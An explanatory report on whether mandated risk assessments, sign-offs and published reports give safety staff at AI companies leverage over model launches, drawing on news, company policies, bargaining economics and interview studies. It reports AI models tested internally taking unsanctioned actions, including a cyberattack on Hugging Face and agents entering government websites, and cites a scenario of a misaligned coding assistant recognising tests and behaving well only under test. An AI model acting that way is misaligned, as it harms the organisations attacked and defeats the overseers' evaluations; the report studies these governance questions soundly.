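# Required Assessments and Sign-offs as Leverage for Safety Staff in AI Companies

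## Safety staff, release decisions and the pressure to ship

Companies that build large AI models employ safety staff to find a model's dangers before the public can use it. These staff assess what a model can do and how it behaves, or check that the company follows its own safety rules. Other employees build and sell the model. In the weeks before a launch, the two groups often want different things, and the executives who decide between them are responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety.

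Laws and company policies now require certain steps for a launch, such as a written risk assessment, a named person's approval or a published report. These steps might protect the public directly, because someone looks for dangers that would otherwise go unnoticed. They might also give safety staff leverage, meaning the ability to delay, change or stop a launch. It is much harder to establish whether the steps give staff this leverage than whether they produce documents.

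### Who the safety staff are

Evaluators design and run tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Red-teamers attack the model and its safeguards the way a hostile user would. Policy staff write and interpret the safety framework, which sets out the risks the company measures, the thresholds for those risks, and what the company must do when a model crosses one. Compliance staff check that the company follows the law and its own rules.

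Staff with safety responsibilities hold a range of job titles. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. The people who may propose changes to it include the heads of safety systems and of preparedness (the work on catastrophic risks), the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), approves relevant development and launch decisions, reviews major contracts and monitors whether safety work gets enough resources.

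Outside evaluators are in a different position from safety staff, even when they work on site. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) the pilot programme looked much more restrictive. OpenAI does not decide these evaluators' promotions, but they see only what the company lets them see, which is usually less than an employee sees.

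### From training to launch

Testing often starts before a model has finished training. OpenAI tests for four kinds of severe harm: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation of the public, and loss of human control over the model. For manipulation, it calls its approach exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after launch. For most tests, evaluators set a performance level in advance. A model that reaches this level may have crossed a capability threshold, so experts, red-teamers and sometimes outside firms examine it more closely.

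No test score is decisive by itself. OpenAI describes the final determination as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged in the same notice that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". People can dispute a finding that rests on judgement, and they do so with a launch date already scheduled.

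Next, staff write up the results, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and an internal group advises on them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes "recommendations to leadership" (OpenAI, 2025), and the company then records a written justification for accepting the risk. Anthropic's policy sets out a similar sequence for its Risk Reports, which cover all its public models and appear every three to six months, not at each launch. In-house experts draft the report, colleagues look for gaps in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it affects deployment. The board ordinarily learns of the decision afterwards.

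The company then releases the product, usually with a system card, a public document that describes the tests and their results. At almost every stage, executives make the decision after safety staff give them findings and advice.

### Why safety staff start from a weak position

The most obvious reason safety staff may hesitate to object to a launch is that they work for the people they would have to obstruct, who control their pay, projects and jobs. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) interpreted the dismissals as a signal that the company would tolerate only so much dissent. OpenAI instead said the employees had breached the trust that keeps its systems safe, and Curi does not say whether they worked on safety. Colleagues deciding whether to object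 to a launch may still see the dismissals as a warning against dissent.

A company's accounts can show the money at stake in a release and the cost of safety measures, but not the accidents those measures prevent. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic in September as preparing stock market listings at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, which they would have to justify with better and better models. Anthropic has since gone public. Mills also cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. On the safety side, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If an evaluator delays a launch for a month and no accident follows, the company sees only the lost sales, whether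 or not the delay was necessary.

Competition adds to the pressure to ship. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher who said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Anthropic has written a similar argument into its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the February 2026 version, arguing that if careful developers pause while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not rise. The Decoder also cited reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened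 its safety reviews since GPT-4.

The argument that a worse company will ship first may well be correct, but safety staff cannot answer it from what they know. A red-teamer can show that a model helps with a cyberattack, but her test results have no bearing on what another company will release.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers alike as caught in a race that they could not safely slow alone, and as asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. The conflict over releases is therefore not simply between cautious staff and reckless bosses. An executive who would like to wait, but thinks waiting would put the company at a disadvantage in the market, may even welcome a rule that requires it.

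### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the matter said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

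In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the pace of releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The spokesperson gave the example of a recent model, saying that delays to its pretraining (the first, long phase of training) had made time for more security.

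The article's anonymous sources describe a fear about what executives will do. The article names no launch that executives pushed through over a recorded objection, and the models that worried people most were still unreleased. It is decent evidence that many insiders do not trust these disputes to go their way, but it shows little about how they end. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who spent three years at the two companies and resigned from Anthropic in September, went further under his own name. According to PBS, he said that both cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. This is also a judgement about priorities rather than an account of a particular decision.

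Some employees have plenty of leverage without a formal mandate. Curi describes a small group of elite researchers who openly contradict company strategy, the most sought-after of whom receive pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. Researchers also say they helped to push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, although OpenAI attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology. These researchers have leverage because a rival would hire them immediately, and Curi's examples mostly concern lobbying and politics, not launches. Compliance officers and mid-level evaluators have nothing like this leverage, so if required steps make a difference to anyone's standing, it is more likely to be theirs.

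### Who requires a step, and what the step is

A mandate can come from a law, a regulator's or court's order, or the company's own policy. In practice, these mandates differ mainly in who can revoke them.

A company cannot repeal a law, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act now apply to the largest developers. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet both. A government order binds one named company, usually after something has gone wrong there; the US Federal Trade Commission has used such orders to impose privacy programmes on technology companies. A company's own policy binds it only as long as the company keeps it. Anthropic calls its scaling policy "voluntary". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to it, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with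 a role in choosing directors.

Anthropic has often used its freedom to revise the policy, putting five versions into effect between February and July 2026. In its first year under the policy, the company finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushed tests would be worse. That may be true, but a company cannot extend a statutory deadline for itself. Not all revisions loosen the rules. The one of 29 April 2026 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

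A safety step may be required by law, by company policy, or by both. OpenAI's governance framework is its legally required document in California, while a separate policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers practices that go beyond the law. When a safety employee says "we have to do this", it helps to know which document she means.

The steps are of three kinds. The first is an assessment, a required study that ends in a written finding. An assessment is only advice unless its finding has a set consequence. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model at that level, and the finding meant that the company's policy required stronger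 safeguards.

A sign-off is a recorded approval from a named person or body that is required before the next step may begin. It becomes a veto if the signatory can refuse and nobody in the line of business can override them. Many sign-offs are not vetoes, and an organisation chart will not always show which ones are.

Publishing findings lets people outside the company check them, or notice when one is missing. In 2026, for example, the forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* compared the timing of one model's launch with the publication rule in Anthropic's own policy. Outsiders can hardly do the same for sign-offs, since they seldom learn that someone withheld one.

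A step can also come too late. If companies keep their strongest models for internal use, as some of the Axios sources propose, a check required only at public launch never covers those models. Anthropic's policy partly closes this gap by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by trial, error and reward.

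### What would count as leverage

The best evidence of leverage would be a launch that safety staff delayed or changed and that would otherwise have gone ahead as planned. That last condition is hard to establish. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that its researchers had voiced. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar": it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay suggests leverage, but Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports other circumstances that could also explain it. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives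 were due to meet President Trump the next day. We can't tell from this episode whether the researchers' objection would have been enough without those circumstances.

Changed launches raise the same problem, because a company can change a launch substantially on safety grounds without a required step forcing it to. According to the system card, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, does not. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its large jump in capabilities. The company said at the time that the requirements of its scaling policy were not the reason.

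A less dramatic sign is whether the final report keeps the findings in an evaluator's draft, such as a judgment that a risk is serious. Outsiders rarely see drafts, but Anthropic's process at least creates a record, since the internal criticism goes with the report to the two people who approve it and then to the board and the trust. At least 200 employees receive the final report unredacted, so some of them could notice if a finding had been removed.

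Staff numbers, budgets, computing resources and access to the board also matter, but less. They are easy to measure but are poor predictors of who wins arguments about a launch, because a large, well-funded safety department with a regular slot at board meetings can still lose every one.

Giving safety staff more power over releases may not reduce harm. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing internally took unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even a perfect veto over public releases would not have prevented this, because the companies had not released the models. Harm can also fall without safety staff gaining power, for example when a required test gives engineers a clear target and they fix a fault before anybody has to object. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance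 with its scaling policy about once a year. Under the policy, that review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass such a review every year even if its safety staff had never changed a launch.

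## How a required step changes a launch decision

A safety review delays a launch whether or not it finds anything, so an executive who wants to launch on schedule will ask what the company gains from it. Writing her decision as a small calculation helps show how a mandate can change it, and how a company can meet a mandate while learning almost nothing about its AI model.

### The executive's calculation

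Let D be the cost of the delay, mostly lost sales and ground lost to competitors. Let r be the chance that the AI model has a serious fault, and H the company's loss if it launches with that fault. If the executive cares only about the company's money, she allows the review when

D < r × H

This overstates the review's value a little, because it assumes that reviewers would catch any fault and that engineers could fix it at no cost. H also leaves out harm to people who will never sue the company or stop buying from it. A fault that costs the public billions may cost the company far less, so an executive who counts only H will skip some reviews that the public would want.

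A mandate adds a penalty. If q is the chance that someone detects a skipped review, and F is the penalty for skipping it, she allows the review when

D < r × H + q × F

The added term comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On that assumption, a 5% chance of a $100 million fine deters someone indifferent to risk as much as a 50% chance of a $10 million fine. Becker added that people with judicial experience generally think the probability of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment. If that is also true of executives, q × F overstates the effect of a large fine that regulators rarely impose.

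In a hypothetical launch, a review would cost $20 million in delay, and there is a 2% chance of a serious fault that would cost $500 million. The expected loss is $10 million, which is less than the cost of the review, so the executive skips it. Safety staff could change her mind by persuading her that the risk is above 4%, but they have little evidence of that before the review.

Suppose that a law requires the review and sets a fine of $1 million, and that regulators detect half of all skipped reviews. The expected fine adds $0.5 million to the $10 million, and she still skips the review. Suppose instead that the fine is 3% of turnover and the company turns over $30 billion a year, which makes the fine $900 million. Even if regulators detect only 5% of skipped reviews, the expected penalty is $45 million, and the review goes ahead. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models,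 block market access* that EU regulators can fine AI providers up to 3% of global turnover, so the figure is realistic as a ceiling.

### What a bad finding adds

Suppose the review finds signs of a fault, raising the estimated risk from 2% to 20%. The expected loss is now $100 million, so a $40 million repair is worth paying for if it removes the fault. At a 2% risk, the same repair would have cost four times the expected loss it prevented.

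The executive pays for the repair because she has learned something about the AI model, not to avoid a penalty. The company has done the review, so it owes no fine whether or not it fixes anything.

She might have foreseen that a review could save money this way, but that would not have been enough to make her choose one. If the average risk is 2%, a review can raise the estimate to 20% in at most one case in ten. The company would save $60 million in that case, after paying for the repair, so the expected saving before the review is at most $6 million, while the delay costs $20 million. But once the mandate has forced her to accept the delay and she has the finding, acting on it is cheaper than ignoring it. Safety staff gain leverage at this point because they have evidence they could not have produced without the review.

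A bad finding can also change who gets the AI model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release of an AI model that helps both software defenders and attackers. A company chooses when each side gets access, weighing the defenders' welfare against the opportunity cost of a delayed release. With figures calibrated to real vulnerabilities, both the defenders and the company do best when the defenders get the model before everyone else. Staff who cannot get a delay might therefore persuade the company to stage the release, which would let it start selling to some customers. However, Landolt and colleagues assume that the company counts the defenders' welfare in its own payoff, so an executive who counts only D and H may be less willing to agree.

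### Defaults, deadlines and written records

A mandate can help safety staff even if the penalty is small, because it changes what happens when people fail to agree. Without a required step, a launch goes ahead on its scheduled date unless someone stops it. If an evaluator and a product manager are still arguing on that date, the product manager wins. With a required sign-off, the launch waits, and the person who wants to skip the review has to find someone willing to grant an exception.

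*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes the same logic in international negotiations. People deciding whether to ratify a deal compare it with having no deal, and those who would lose little without one can hold out for better terms. A required sign-off puts safety staff in that position, because the product manager now loses sales in a stalemate, while safety staff lose much less. This advantage disappears if exceptions are easy to get, for example if a vice-president grants them by email in five minutes.

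A fixed review period also protects staff from pressure to rush their checks. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) considers a boss who can start checking a proposal only when it reaches her, and who loses profit for every day she spends checking. The sooner the product will become obsolete, the less time she spends, and sometimes she approves it without checking at all. This problem is acute for AI companies because a competitor's next model can make their own look old within months. If a law or policy sets a minimum period, nobody can bring the launch forward by cutting the checks short.

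Aghion and Tirole also pointed out that a subordinate whose project the boss would dislike may want to submit it late, because the boss then has less reason to look closely. A product team with a doubtful model has the same incentive. Starting the review period on the day the team hands over the finished model removes this advantage, but safety staff may still spend half of that period waiting for computing power or access.

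A written assessment also makes it harder for the company to claim later that it did not know about a fault. If the AI model causes harm, lawyers and regulators may find a document in which staff described the fault before launch. The record therefore raises H for an executive who ignores a finding. If it added $200 million to the company's loss in the invented example, the expected loss at a 20% risk would rise from $100 million to $140 million, and the executive would have reason to approve a more expensive repair.

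Unfortunately, the same record gives the executive a reason to avoid the review, and company lawyers a reason to ask staff to soften their wording or raise objections only in conversation. A mandate prevents the executive from avoiding the review, but staff can still come under pressure over the wording unless the rule specifies what the document must contain.

An outside reader makes it riskier to skip a review or hand in a thin one. Colleagues may accept a weak report because they all want the launch to go ahead, but a regulator has no stake in the launch date. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose AI models on 24 August 2026. An evaluator drafting an assessment can now tell her colleagues that the AI Office may ask about it. A regulator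 will notice a missing test more easily than a poor judgement, though, because it knows far less about the model than the company does.

### Staff who can say their hands are tied

If a compliance officer refuses to approve a launch on her own judgement, her colleagues can dispute that judgement. They have less reason to press her if she can say that the law gives her no choice. The economist Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* why losing freedom can help a negotiator: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

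His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller will not believe him if he just says that $16,000 is his limit. So he makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, she can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

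In Schelling's example, a buyer bets a third party that he won't pay more than a set price, so that he can credibly refuse to go higher. Schelling points out that the seller can offer the third party money to release the buyer. Safety staff who rely on company policy have the same problem, because a product manager can ask the executives who wrote the policy for an exemption. A law binds them more firmly. In Schelling's example from diplomacy, American negotiators can hold their position because a law limits what they may concede and Congress will not meet in time to change it.

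Staking one's reputation on a negotiating position works only if other people can see both the position and the outcome. A secret sign-off is therefore a poor way for safety staff to commit themselves, because nobody outside would know if they gave in. Executives can also use publicity to commit themselves. An executive who announces a launch date to customers and investors makes it harder for herself to wait, and she can then tell safety staff that she can't delay. Schelling warned that if two sides commit themselves to incompatible positions, they may reach a stalemate.

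Putnam extended the idea to negotiators who must satisfy people at home as well as the other side. His main case is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus, Japan pledged faster growth and the United States promised to free its oil prices. Within each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. In Japan, the trade ministry and its allies used American pressure as an argument against the finance ministry. One finance ministry insider attributed the result to "Seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics", while a trade ministry official guessed fifty-fifty.

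Putnam concluded that the foreign pressure was necessary, but would not have been enough without supporters inside each government. Safety staff are often outnumbered as those supporters were, and a law could give them an argument that colleagues cannot dismiss as personal preference. The comparison is imperfect because the governments at Bonn traded concessions, while a company usually gets nothing in return for obeying a law. Still, his account suggests that a legal requirement will have the most effect where someone inside the company already wants to use it.

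### Who really decides

Safety staff with a formal right to refuse may have little influence in practice. Aghion and Tirole distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule her subordinate, but if he knows much more than she does and their aims are similar enough, she will approve what he proposes because her own choice might be worse.

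In their model, the boss and the subordinate each put effort into learning about possible projects. If the boss learns the facts, she chooses the project she prefers. If only the subordinate learns them, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. Suppose the boss learns the facts 10% of the time and the subordinate, independently, 90%. His proposal is then approved in 81% of cases, although he has no formal right to decide.

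When executives decide and safety staff advise, the staff gain influence because they know the test results. But if a safety officer must sign for a launch and sees only the product team's summary, the team has the real authority even though she holds the veto. The problem gets worse if she has to sign for many products. Aghion and Tirole found that an overloaded boss endorses projects she would have rejected if she'd had time to study them.

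A safety officer who cannot run the tests herself still has one good option, which is to withhold her signature until the team shows her results she can check. The team's assurance alone would leave her no better informed. Aghion and Tirole noted that a boss who can verify evidence may similarly refuse to approve anything until her subordinate shows her evidence that rules out the harmful projects.

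A veto can also encourage staff to learn more. In the model, a subordinate has less reason to investigate if his boss can overrule him. His incentive is proportional to 1 − E if she can overrule him and to 1 − βE if she cannot, where E is the chance that she learns the facts and β is the share of his benefit he can expect when she gets her way. If E is 50% and β is 20%, the incentive rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when she can no longer overrule him. It rises further because she puts in less effort once she has given up the decision. An evaluator who knows that her finding will decide the launch likewise has more reason to run a difficult test.

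The effect can reverse if the subordinate has an option that suits him without any investigation. For a safety officer, that option may be refusal. If the company will blame her for an accident but not for a delay, she can protect herself by refusing every launch without investigating. A rule that requires written reasons for a refusal would make this harder.

A veto may also leave safety staff with less information. Aghion and Tirole showed that subordinates whose aims differ sharply from their boss's may tell her less when she has the final say, because she could use what they tell her to overrule them. Product engineers may become less candid once a safety officer can stop their launch, so the officer may need a right to see test results as well as a veto.

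### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a signature can tell an executive. Suppose again that the risk of a serious fault is 2%, and assume for simplicity that reviewers never raise a false alarm. If the review catches a share c of faults, the risk that remains after a pass is

r × (1 − c) / (1 − r × c)

If 20 of 1,000 AI models have a serious fault, the risk that any one model is faulty is 2%. A review that catches 80% of the faulty models stops 16 and passes 984, four of them faulty, so the risk for a model that passes falls to about 0.4%. A review that catches only 10% stops two and passes 998, 18 of them faulty, so the risk is still about 1.8%.

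With a possible loss of $500 million, the strong review cuts the expected loss from a passed model to about $2 million, and the weak one cuts it to about $9 million. Both end in the same signature, and either may save the company from a fine for skipping the review. If the weak review costs $2 million in delay and the strong one $20 million, the total cost, including expected losses, is about $11 million for the weak review and $22 million for the strong one, so an executive who minimises the company's costs will choose the weak one. The threat of a fine got her to hold a review, but ensuring a good one requires a rule about its contents or a reader who can tell a strong review from a weak one.

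If something goes wrong, she can still point to the weak signature and tell the board, a regulator or a court that safety staff approved the launch. The staff may be worse off than if they had never had to sign, because they now share the blame for a decision they had no way to judge.

Tests may have low catch rates for some of the faults that worry safety staff most. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes an imaginary company that runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and deploys it only if it never produces insecure code on purpose. The company initially sees a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it would prefer to produce such code once deployed. If a misaligned assistant could recognise the tests and behave well in all of them, the catch rate would be zero, and a perfect score would leave the company's estimate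 at 50%.

### When the premises fail

The calculation assumes an executive who weighs only the company's money, but some executives may share the staff's concern. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted a stricter version of California's AI safety law, which it had earlier opposed. The request followed the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI may also have wanted its rivals to bear the same costs, so the request is weak evidence of what its executives privately believe.

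The model also shows why an executive who would like to wait might welcome a law. Suppose that $12 million of the $20 million delay cost in the invented example is business lost to a rival that skips its review. A rule that binds both companies would cut the delay cost to $8 million, which is less than the $10 million expected loss, so the company would gain from doing the review even without a fine. Such an executive may even want to look reluctant. According to Putnam, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt "let himself be pushed" at Bonn into a stimulus that he privately favoured but might not have been able to enact alone.

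Penalties also have to be credible. With a $900 million fine, the executive in the example allows the review once the chance of detection is above about 1.1%. If she expects regulators to settle for $50 million, that chance has to be above 20%. The European rules faced their first test in October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By late November, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Those questions should persuade executives that someone is looking, but executives can learn little from them about the size of any fine. A fine also cannot deter companies where the law does not apply. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported such a gap in the case of OpenAI's models.

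A mandate could even make a review less likely if it replaces goodwill. Suppose the executive in the example thinks that doing the right thing is worth $15 million to her company. That and the $10 million expected loss together exceed the $20 million cost of a delay, so she holds the review voluntarily. Then a law introduces the $1 million fine, with a 50% chance of detection. If she now regards safety as a matter for the legal department and values doing the right thing at only $5 million, the total falls to $15.5 million and she skips the review.

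A large fine would prevent that outcome, but she might still replace a careful voluntary study with the shortest one the law allows. Sociologists have studied this kind of symbolic compliance in many industries. In a related observation, Putnam noted that foreign pressure can provoke a backlash at home, especially if people see its source as an adversary. He thought backlash was less common than helpful pressure, because governments tend to stop pressing in public when it backfires. A legislature is less able to back off, since it writes one rule for all companies, including those that asked for it.

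## What staff at technology companies say about required reviews

Schelling's argument implies that staff who can point to a requirement will win disputes they would lose if they relied only on their own judgement. People who do "responsible AI" work at technology companies are well placed to say whether this happens. They look for bias, privacy problems and other harms in AI products and try to get product teams to fix them, often shortly before a launch.

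Like safety staff, responsible AI staff depend on other people to act on what they find, but they work mostly on fairness and similar issues, not on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of this work published before September 2025. Most concerned older systems that predict or classify, and the review named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places that still needed study. Five of the review's nine authors work in the industry it describes, at Microsoft Research.

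Researchers used interviews in 106 of the 161 studies and controlled experiments in only two. They therefore know a lot about how staff see their own position, but very little about whether reviews changed any launches.

### Persuasion without authority

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, before many companies had formal reviews. Eleven of them did responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. They most commonly said that their organisations acted only under outside pressure, for example from the press. Some made use of this by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", a reference to the American investigative news outlet. They were trying to raise the executive's estimate of what a fault would cost the company.

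Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found much the same a few years later. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom did or had done ethics work at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars. They called these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because the workers had no authority over products and had to win each change by persuasion. Product teams were mostly friendly. One former employee said that nobody opposed her suggestions, but teams told her they had no time because they had to launch. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back his team if it got in the way of a launch.

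The ethics workers built alliances and presented their concerns as matters of product quality. One said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. Frequent reorganisations could break up these alliances. For example, one intern had three bosses in three months.

The same intern worked at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that leaving the product alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, but he doesn't think he ever saw evidence that concrete. Safety staff who ask for a delay before they have done a review face the same difficulty.

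Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. This could bias the results in either direction, because people with a grievance may have been more eager to talk, while those in the most serious disputes may have risked the most by talking. One of the four authors worked at Google, but a Stanford researcher conducted all the interviews.

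### Vetoes, checklists and impact assessments

When Rakova and colleagues asked their interviewees to describe an ideal future, most imagined that companies would require reviews and reports before releasing new features. At a separate workshop at a machine-learning conference, 13 groups of four to six people discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups went further and wanted people at many levels, including individual employees, internal oversight committees, investors and board members, to be able to veto a system. They thought nobody should be able to overrule a veto.

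The workshop is evidence of what committed people want, but not of how a veto works in practice. Rakova and colleagues described the participants, who also came from universities, government and civil society, as "highly self-selected". The participants had also heard a presentation of the interview findings just before making their proposals. Giving so many people a veto could also increase refusals made only to avoid blame.

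Madaio and colleagues designed fairness checklists with practitioners in 2020, and the practitioners thought these could support individual advocates. An employee who raises a problem because a form asks about it takes less personal risk than one who brings it up unprompted. According to Deng and colleagues, early research found that practitioners rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work, but by 2024 data scientists and product managers were adapting the items and building them into their own routines.

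The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had mixed feelings about checklists. They did not expect a completed checklist to fix any problems by itself, but thought it could alert expert reviewers, who would then talk to the product team in more depth. On this view, a checklist helps only if the company employs such reviewers and gives them time to respond.

A few interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment classed a product as a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve it. Interviewees usually viewed this favourably, partly because early advice could still shape a design, while late advice led to a scramble before launch. AI companies can copy this only in part, because evaluators can plan tests and safeguards before training starts but cannot measure what a model can do until some version of it exists.

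### When review is a fixed step of release

By 2023 some companies had introduced the required reviews that people had hoped for in 2019. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 US-based professionals from eight companies between February and July 2023. At the companies with the most established processes, product teams had to pass several checkpoints, and named individuals reviewed and approved the stages of a release. One participant described the responsible-AI review as just another step alongside the privacy, security and accessibility reviews.

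These reviews were often voluntary at first. Staff were "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part, until company leaders made the process compulsory. Product teams then expected the review and had to think about possible harms in advance. They also had to submit documents such as risk assessments and test results. Senior leaders appeared to read these closely, sometimes questioning whether a team had picked only its best data. Reviewers could require essential changes before release and leave slower fixes for later versions.

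Ahlawat and colleagues concluded that a fixed release process gave staff more power in negotiations, but that product teams still made the final decisions. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined release procedures had three months to work on a major product before it shipped, and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

The same scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team feared misuse and wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs, but the product team saw the feature as a selling point and refused. The product team kept the feature but accepted cautious recommendations for other parts of the system, so the review gave the ethics team some leverage. The scientist also said that product teams had not given reviewers access to a version of the system that matched what customers would use, so the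 reviewers had to write their own software to collect its outputs.

These examples all come from one person. They show that a company can have a formal review and still ignore its reviewers, but not how often this happens. They also fit Aghion and Tirole's condition that the two sides' aims must be similar. A product manager who wants to sell a feature may understand a reviewer's findings and still reject the advice.

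Some reviewers don't want the final say. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed saw good analysis as their main contribution and thought they lacked the background to make the final trade-offs. Even the scientist with three months to work on a launch thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. Staff who see their role this way may not use a veto if the company gives them one.

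Many participants knew little about what product teams did with their findings. Ahlawat and colleagues suggested finding out by counting how often a company approves an update that has failed a fairness threshold. That count would be much better evidence of leverage than an interview. Ali and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said that clients had failed to implement some of their recommendations, but this figure does not measure the share of recommendations that clients ignored.

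Deng and colleagues write that formal review has continued to spread. More recent studies describe mandatory checklists, internal audits and committees that oversee responsible-AI work. But company boards that review algorithms are still fairly rare, and they often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process.

### What product managers say

Responsible-AI staff tend to describe product managers as the people who decide, but product managers often disagree. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs, mostly in the United States and Britain. The managers saw themselves as upholding standards that more senior people had set. If they are right, a reviewer who persuades a product manager may still have to persuade someone higher up.

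Some managers assumed that another team was dealing with the risks. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". A signature from one department can make everyone else less careful, a drawback of required sign-offs that advocates of a veto may overlook. Safety staff then need to catch problems that a product team might otherwise have noticed.

Product managers most often chose practices that needed few resources and did not slow the product, such as checking a model's outputs for obvious errors or keeping private data out of it. In the survey, 47% said they had taken steps to protect privacy, but only 25% had audited AI tools and 14% had done red-teaming or other adversarial testing. About a fifth had taken none of the steps the survey listed. One interviewee said that promotions depended on shipping products, so blocking a launch without telling people how to proceed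 would be a disaster.

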